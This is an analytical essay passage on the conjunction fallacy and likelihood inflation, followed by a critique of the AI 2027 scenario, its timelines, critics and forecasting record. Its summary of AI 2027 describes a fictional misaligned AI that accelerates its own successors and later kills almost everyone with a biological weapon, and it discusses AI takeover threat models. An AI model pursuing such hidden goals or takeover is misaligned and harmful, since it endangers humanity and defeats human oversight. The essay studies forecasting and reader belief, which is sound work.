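A person can obey the conjunction rule and still have an inflated estimate. Suppose a councillor puts the chance of a flood at 20 percent, then reads the fish market scenario and raises her estimate to 35 percent. She would give the whole scenario, with its pumps and ambulances, 5 percent. She commits no fallacy, because she rates the whole scenario as less likely than a flood, but she has added 15 percentage points without any new evidence. Hirt and Markman's baseball followers, who rated the Montreal Expos' chances higher if they had explained an Expos win, were also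 judging a single event.

Her colleague can also commit the fallacy while underestimating the flood, for example by giving the flood 4 percent and the scenario 6 when the evidence supports 10 percent for the flood. Tversky and Kahneman regard the conjunction fallacy as a symptom of a wider tendency to overestimate events that fit a familiar pattern or come easily to mind. The fallacy is useful to researchers because they can detect it without knowing the true probability. But evidence that it is rarer than the Linda problem suggested doesn't show that likelihood inflation is also rare.

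### Objections to the experiments

Some critics think people misread the Linda problem. When "bank teller" is listed alongside "a bank teller and active in the feminist movement", people may take it to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. This may account for some of the answers, but Tversky and Kahneman found the same error among practising physicians who ranked a patient's possible symptoms by likelihood. On average, 91 percent ranked the combination of an unusual symptom and a typical one as more likely than the unusual symptom alone. When asked afterwards, 60 of 62 said they had not assumed that a listed symptom was the patient's only one.

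Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2018), in *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy*, object that outside games of chance people expect to learn from what they hear. They propose that people judge likelihood by how little an event would surprise them, and a measure of surprise need not follow the conjunction rule. In their experiments, the effect weakened when they reworded the problems so that people could not learn from them. This fits the suspicion that some forecasters learned something from the mention of Poland. But it doesn't justify the higher estimate for the longer story, because a forecaster who learns that an invasion could cause a break should raise his estimate of the break as well. Surprise is also a poor guide to betting. Tversky and Kahneman point out that hearing that a tennis champion lost the first set is more surprising than hearing that she lost it and won the match,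 but it would be absurd to bet on the second instead of the first.

Far fewer people judge the more detailed case to be more likely when they estimate counts instead of percentages. In a version of the health survey problem, 65 percent of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. When asked how many of 100 men were in each group, 25 percent made this error, and only 11 percent did if they had first estimated how many were over 55. Counting seems to make people notice that one group lies inside the other. A forecaster could ask the councillors to picture 100 towns like theirs and estimate how many would flood within ten years, then how many would flood after a surge stopped the pumps.

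Paying people for correct answers also reduces the error, at least with the Linda problem. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, repeated the problem with students in California. Of those working alone without a reward for accuracy, 58 percent committed the fallacy. Among those working alone who could earn $4 for the correct answer, 33 percent did, and among those offered the same reward who discussed the problem in groups of three, 10 percent did. Charness and his co-authors conclude that the fallacy has little importance for economics.

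That goes too far, because students in the paid condition also learned that there was a correct answer. This may have prompted them to look for a trick, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the hint. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, real stakes didn't prevent the error. The 125 students bet on which sequence would turn up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. For a chance to win $25, 65 percent chose green-red-green-red-red-red over red-green-red-red-red, even though the shorter sequence appears whenever the longer one does.

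Costello and Watts (2012) argue in *Surprisingly Rational* that people do reason by the laws of probability, but with random errors. In their model, a person estimates how likely an event is by counting cases in memory, and has a small chance *d* of misreading each case. If the true probability is P, the average estimate will be P + d − 2dP. With an error rate of 5 percent, an event with a 2 percent chance gets an average estimate of 6.8 percent, because the event is absent from most cases, so more errors add to the count than subtract from it.

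This model explains unpacking without assuming anything about what the description brings to mind. When someone judges *n* mutually exclusive parts of an event separately, the estimates add up to more than the estimate for the whole, by (n − 1)d on average, so four parts would add 15 points at the same error rate. The model also predicts some conjunction fallacies. If a flood has a 10 percent chance and a flood with pump failure has a 9 percent chance, random errors will often make the second estimate higher than the first.

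Costello and Watts have good evidence that a process like this is at work. For any two events, P(A) + P(B) should equal P(A and B) + P(A or B). People's separate estimates of these four probabilities are biased, but in experiments the two sums were very close on average. If people were only using rules of thumb such as judging by resemblance, there would be no reason to expect the biases to cancel.

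In its simple form, the model predicts that no more than half of people will commit the fallacy on any problem. Costello and Watts attribute the higher rates for Linda to confusing features of the task, and note that better-controlled studies usually find 50 percent or less. The Istanbul result is harder to explain. The simple model also implies that the average estimate for a combination won't exceed the average for its part, except through chance differences between samples, but the forecasters' average was three times as high for the combination. A higher error rate for longer descriptions might explain this, since the estimate for a very rare event would consist almost entirely of error. Costello and Watts mention that error rates could differ in this way, although their simple model assumes that they don't.

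These objections reduce the fallacy mostly where people can compare the two options directly, but a person reading a scenario doesn't have the shorter version beside it. Tversky and Kahneman found that statistical training helped in the most obvious comparisons. On the Linda problem, 36 percent of graduate students who had taken statistics courses made the error, compared with 82 percent of undergraduates. When different people judged each option, training made no difference. The councillors may need someone to ask them the plain question first.

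### Multiplying until nothing seems possible

In his essay "Burdensome Details", Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, argued that the word "and" should have alarmed the forecasters in the Poland experiment. He wrote that readers should take each detail of a story separately and ask how anyone could know it. If a futurist describes a war that starts when China breaks an arms agreement, the reader should ask why it is China, because evidence that such a war could happen isn't evidence for the version in the story.

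But Yudkowsky later warned against an opposite error, which he called the multiple stage fallacy. Someone lists the stages an outcome has to pass through, gives each a moderate probability, multiplies them, and concludes that the outcome is nearly impossible. His example is an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50 percent chance at each, and put his overall chance at 2 percent. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had got through four. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of getting through the last two, while prediction markets put it at 74 percent. Trump later won the nomination.

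Yudkowsky blames three mistakes. People fail to make each probability conditional on the earlier stages, although a candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than he first appeared. They overlook other routes to the outcome, so they treat some stages as required when they aren't. They also avoid extreme probabilities, and the resulting errors compound over a long chain. If each of ten steps has a 95 percent chance but a cautious forecaster writes down 80, her estimate for the whole chain is about 11 percent instead of 60. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *multiple stage fallacy* adds that such arguments may be more persuasive to readers who know about the conjunction fallacy.

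Another of Yudkowsky's examples was Jeff Kaufman's estimate that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would probably fail. Kaufman rejected the charge. He said his probabilities were conditional, and that he had left out other routes because one seemed far more likely than the rest. He also wanted to see more cases before anyone called the method a fallacy. His complaint seems fair. Multiplying is correct when the stages are necessary and the probabilities are properly conditional, and one surprising nomination can't show that the method usually fails. A critic still has to say which stage is unnecessary or which number is too low.

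The most important mistake in judging scenarios is overlooking other routes to the outcome, because a scenario describes only one. Suppose a care home would have to evacuate if a surge knocked out the town's pumps, as it would in 90 percent of cases, and the chance of such a surge within ten years is 10 percent. If the surge doesn't knock out the pumps, there is still a 30 percent chance that something else, such as a river flood or a fire, will force an evacuation.

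| | Chance | Chance of evacuation in that case | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The story happens | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| The story doesn't happen | 90% | 30% | 27% |
| Either way | 100% | | 36% |

The chance that the whole story happens and ends in an evacuation is 9 percent, while the chance of an evacuation for any reason is 36 percent. A councillor caught up in the story may think mostly of the 90 percent chance of an evacuation if the earlier steps happen, and prepare for a near-certain evacuation. Her sceptical colleague may multiply the steps, get 9 percent, and take that for the chance of any evacuation, which is a quarter of the true figure. Even if an engineer proved that no surge could reach the pumps, the chance of an evacuation would fall only from 36 percent to 30 percent.

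## The dispute over whether AI 2027 misleads its readers

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander et al., 2025), published on April 3, 2025, is a story in which an American company builds AI that can replace the company's own researchers. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. He worked on the plot and the forecasts with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

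The story begins in mid-2025 and goes month by month through 2027. In early 2027 the fictional company, OpenBrain, comes close to automating coding, and China steals its best model. OpenBrain's AI then speeds up research on its own successors. Staff find signs that it is *misaligned*, meaning it has goals its makers didn't intend, and a committee votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on and has a superintelligence by December, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer design, which works.

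Kokotajlo and his co-authors call the story their best guess. They say that they aim for "predictive accuracy" and aren't recommending anything, but also that being concrete means depicting one of many possible futures. They therefore can't use Armstrong's defence of scenarios, which is that scenarios help people use a forecast and are not forecasts themselves.

In *50*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Lifland told Filan (2026) that he and his co-authors wrote what they thought most likely on the biggest questions, such as timing, misalignment and government involvement, then filled in details they knew were improbable. He recalled giving perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance to the particular goals the AI develops. He also puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans below 50 percent, and says many of his co-authors were close to 50 percent when they wrote the scenario. The narrative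 presents both the goals and the killing as things that simply happen.

### The year in the title

On November 22, 2025, AI 2027's authors added a note saying that 2027 had been their *modal year* for artificial general intelligence (AGI), the most likely year for it to arrive. Their *median years*, by which AGI was as likely as not to have arrived, were later.

A forecaster's most likely year for AGI and her median year can differ by several years. Suppose she gives AGI a 5 percent chance of arriving before 2027, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 12 percent in 2029, and spreads the rest over later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2029, when the running total first passes 50 percent. She thinks there is a 75 percent chance that AGI won't have arrived by the end of 2027. A title with one year in it gives readers the most likely year in such a forecast but not how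 widely the probability is spread over other years.

Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2027 when the project began and had moved to 2028 by publication. The team kept the earlier date partly because rescheduling the whole plot would have taken a lot of work. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggested treating the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, which implies about a one in five chance of events moving at least that quickly. This clarification is helpful, but the scenario's title doesn't include it.

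Many people took the title as a confident prediction. Lifland told Filan that it contributed to more attention to the exact year than the authors had expected. When Kokotajlo objected on the AI Futures Project's blog that a reader had overstated his confidence, the reader replied that he was far from alone, and that 2027 had become the group's "claim to fame". Newspapers later compared the old modal year with new medians, which made the authors' change of mind look larger than it was. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrects the comparison and concedes that the group had not reported its old medians very prominently. It gives these medians for AGI:

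| Date | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, when work on the first draft began | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, on publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025, when the authors added the note | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

Mistaking a mode for a median makes an event seem more likely by a given date, but this differs from likelihood inflation because a reader could make the same mistake with a one-line forecast. It is also simpler to remedy, since AI 2027 could have given the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 beside its title.

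### Thriller writing and missing probabilities

Of the critics, Gary Marcus comes closest to accusing AI 2027 of making its scenario seem more likely than it is. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, argues that it persuades readers through narrative technique when it should do so through forecasting. The novelist Ewan Morrison helped him identify the devices. For example, readers learn about one new AI model through a briefing to the president, which Marcus says distracts them from the lack of any explanation of how to build it. He also complains that AI 2027 doesn't estimate how likely other scenarios are, and he mentions the Linda problem as a reason to distrust vivid stories.

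Marcus is right that readers get no probability for the story as a whole. The supplements give probabilities for particular milestones, but he notes that only one of the three forecasts for superhuman coding, an early step in the story, gave it even a 50 percent chance by 2027.

The experiments on vividness give him less support than he supposes, because colourful wording alone often has little effect. Causal links have misled people more consistently, and *AI 2027* contains many of them. The theft of the model narrows OpenBrain's lead, the narrow lead makes slowing down seem dangerous, and so the committee has a reason to race. But a reader who thinks the race more likely because of the theft may be right, since the theft would be a real reason to race.

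Marcus then tries to supply the missing probability. He supposes that the plot needs eight developments, gives each a 5 percent chance, and multiplies them as if they were independent. He gets about 4 in 100 billion and concludes that the chance of the human race ending within a decade is indistinguishable from zero. The result depends almost entirely on the 5 percent. With even odds at each step it would be 0.4 percent, and with 80 percent at each step, 17 percent. The steps aren't independent either, because an AI that has automated research makes later advances more likely. His method is close to the multiple stage fallacy. A very low figure is reasonable for the exact plot, and Lifland would agree, but it is little guide to the chance that AI takes over by some other route.

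### Too orderly, too precise and too vague

Lifland told Filan that a writer who always picks the most likely next step will never include an extraordinary event that has a 3 percent chance of happening each month. Yet the chance of at least one such event over the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027 is 63 percent. Lifland thinks AI 2027 perhaps should have included more of these events, though critics would then have pointed out that each one was improbable.

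Many surprises would also delay AI development. A war over Taiwan or a strict new law could hold it up for years, and few lucky discoveries could speed it up by as much. A scenario without surprises would therefore run faster than a typical future, which is one reason the modal year would come before the median. Unlike the complaint about thriller writing, this objection implies that the scenario errs in a particular direction, by moving too fast.

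The models in the supplements raise a different problem, because a reader may trust the story on the strength of graphs she hasn't examined. A blogger known as titotal did examine the timeline models and argued that they don't justify the impression of rigour. The models extrapolate *time horizons*, the length of task (measured by how long a person would need) that an AI can complete at a given success rate. In one version, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period:

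4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in less than four years, whether it starts at fifteen minutes or at a fraction of a second. Much of the forecast that seems to come from the data comes instead from an assumption about how fast the doubling times shrink.

Lifland told Filan that titotal had made some good points, which led him to adjust the model, but he rejected the argument that this kind of modelling has little value. He also said that the timeline models mostly explained the authors' reasoning, and that they had not worked out the date from the models and then written the plot around it. A reader who assumes they did may count the same opinion twice, once in the story and again in the graph. Still, the models gave median dates of 2027 and 2028 for superhuman coding, and Lifland moved his own median for AGI earlier partly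 because of them.

Shahin Kaveh, a physicist and science fiction writer, wants extinction scenarios to include more detail, whereas Marcus sees too much storytelling. In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (2026), Kaveh complains that these scenarios contain tens of thousands of words on the computer science but only two or three vague paragraphs on the killing. He thinks the physical steps are the hard part, because an AI would have to move material around the world and prepare a coordinated attack without anyone noticing.

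This suggests that detail elsewhere in a scenario can make a barely described step seem more likely. By the time readers reach 2030, they have followed the AI through years of carefully explained progress, and may accept the last step without asking how it would work. A full description of the attack would help readers judge it only if they checked the logistics. Otherwise, it might just make the attack easier to imagine.

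### How far the defences answer the charge

Kokotajlo and colleagues defend concreteness by arguing that claims about the future are often frustratingly vague. They make definite predictions and ask others to state their disagreements, so that people can see years later who was right. Almost any outcome would fit the claim that AI will "transform society", but a forecast of a company's revenue in September 2026 can be checked against the actual figure. This is a good defence against the charge of evasiveness, but it does less to address likelihood inflation, because readers form their beliefs when they read the story, before most of the claims can be checked.

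A second defence is that authors learn from writing a scenario. Lifland told Filan that the AI 2027 team tried for a while to write a good ending in which the world had more than two or three months to make AI safe, but had trouble writing anything realistic. They learned from the attempt how much a good outcome depended on geopolitical assumptions. The AI Futures Project now challenges anyone with a policy for advanced AI to put it through "scenario scrutiny", which means writing out in a concrete story how the policy would unfold, to see where it fails. In a comment on the project's blog, Kokotajlo said a plan is weaker if it works only when a major actor behaves against its own incentives, though the planner may have a good argument that the actor will do so.

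Scenario scrutiny doesn't require anyone to overestimate how likely a scenario is. A plan that fails because no one has the authority to halt a training run fails whether the danger has a 2 percent chance or a 40 percent chance. This is a strong defence of writing scenarios, but a weaker defence of publishing them for a wide audience. Lifland gave Filan another reason for publishing them widely, which is that a scenario "feels more pressing or real" than an abstract argument, but critics worry about that very feeling.

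Spending over a year explaining how AGI arrives in 2027 may also have led the writers to overestimate how likely that was. Between the start of the project and publication, Kokotajlo's reported median became one year later and Lifland's became seven years earlier. Lifland attributes his change to the models, to faster progress than he had expected and, for one revision, to time spent around people who expected AGI sooner. With only two people, whose estimates changed for many reasons, we can't tell how writing the scenario affected those estimates.

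The third defence is that the authors offered alternatives. They wrote two endings, partly because they worried that a single one would make them seem too confident, and they planned to give thousands of dollars in prizes for rival scenarios. The second ending may well make extinction seem less likely. It can't make the rapid timeline seem less likely, because the endings split only after AI has automated most of OpenBrain's research, so even someone who reads both never imagines a decade of slow progress.

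Rival scenarios could fill that gap, but Lifland told Filan that he was disappointed by how few good ones appeared. Even a good one might not help much if people only read it, because considering an alternative has worked best when people come up with a believable one themselves. Of the three defences, rival scenarios address likelihood inflation most directly, and the authors have had the least success with them.

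### The record by late 2026

Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the project's own predictions for 2025 with what had happened. It estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65 percent of the pace in the story, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. Scores on a coding benchmark reached 74.5 percent by mid-2025 instead of the predicted 85, but OpenAI's annual revenue, at about $20 billion, slightly exceeded the prediction. The 65 percent figure is an average by category, and counting every prediction equally raises it to 75 percent because almost half of the predictions concerned computing power.

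Meanwhile, the authors' expectations changed by years. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the original models and put full automation of coding about three to five years later than they had. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Then AI progressed faster than they expected. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used this estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate on November 10 that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, a level the story reaches five months later. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of that much acceleration by November below 4 percent. Lifland,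 Halstead and their colleagues all now expect an AI that outperforms human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people are revising their estimates too fast. He points out that METR's findings are about automating AI research and don't show whether an AI that excels at research would soon excel at everything else. Progress in other fields might depend on data that is slow to collect. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from excelling at research to excelling at everything else within a few months, and this step, the most important in the scenario, is still untested.

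*AI 2027* was more accurate than most forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting world events, had underestimated AI the most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. AI solved one in 2026. Todd counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the story, although that range comes from the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*. In the story, the leading AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

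Kokotajlo had written an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that its technical predictions held up and most of its political and cultural ones did not. Kokotajlo foresaw chatbots, models that write out their reasoning, and training runs costing over $100 million. He also expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided along ideological lines, and neither happened as he described. Nardo sees the same pattern in *AI 2027*. In that scenario China centralises its AI companies by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another.

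*AI 2027* presents its technical and political predictions with the same confidence. Its endings depend mostly on politics, including a vote and a deal between the United States and China, so its good record on technical predictions is a poor reason to trust the endings.

### What a fair test of readers would need

Whether *AI 2027* proves accurate doesn't settle whether it inflated readers' beliefs. Suppose a reader in 2025 thought superhuman AI research had a 5 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027. The scenario's arguments justified raising her estimate to 15 percent, but after imagining the story she raised it to 30. If the AI arrives on schedule, 30 percent will look like a better estimate than 15, but the extra 15 points will still have come from likelihood inflation.

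A story can inflate readers' estimates without its forecast being too high. If an estimate began too low, as the sceptical councillor's did, inflation can bring it closer to the truth, and Todd's findings suggest that many people underestimated AI progress. A critic who shows that the story persuades readers by appealing to their imagination still has to argue separately about when AI will arrive.

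The evidence about actual readers is anecdotal. Lifland told Filan that many people had changed their minds in the right direction, towards thinking AGI could come quickly. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, doubts that such warnings convince many people outside a small community and reports that an audience laughed when he asked about it at a book talk. Marcus relies on the Linda problem, which involved neither AI nor a long story. None of them measured what readers believed before and after reading.

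An experiment could test whether the vividness of *AI 2027* changes readers' forecasts, using people who don't already know the scenario. The researchers would first ask them for the probability of several outcomes by several dates, such as superhuman AI research by the end of 2028, and then assign them at random to four groups. One group would read the scenario. Another would read the same facts and arguments as a plain report, with no characters or plot. A third would read an equally vivid story in which AI develops slowly, and a fourth would read something unrelated. Everyone would answer the same questions after reading and again a month later.

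Comparing the plain report with the unrelated text would measure the effect of the arguments, and comparing the scenario with the plain report would measure what the story added. If the slow story lowered people's estimates by about as much as the fast one raised them, without giving better reasons, that would be strong evidence that imagining the events caused the changes. The questions would have to cover each outcome however it came about, because readers could reject every detail of the plot and still raise their estimate of extinction. If answers typically vary by about 25 percentage points from person to person, detecting a 5-point difference between two groups would take roughly 400 people in each.
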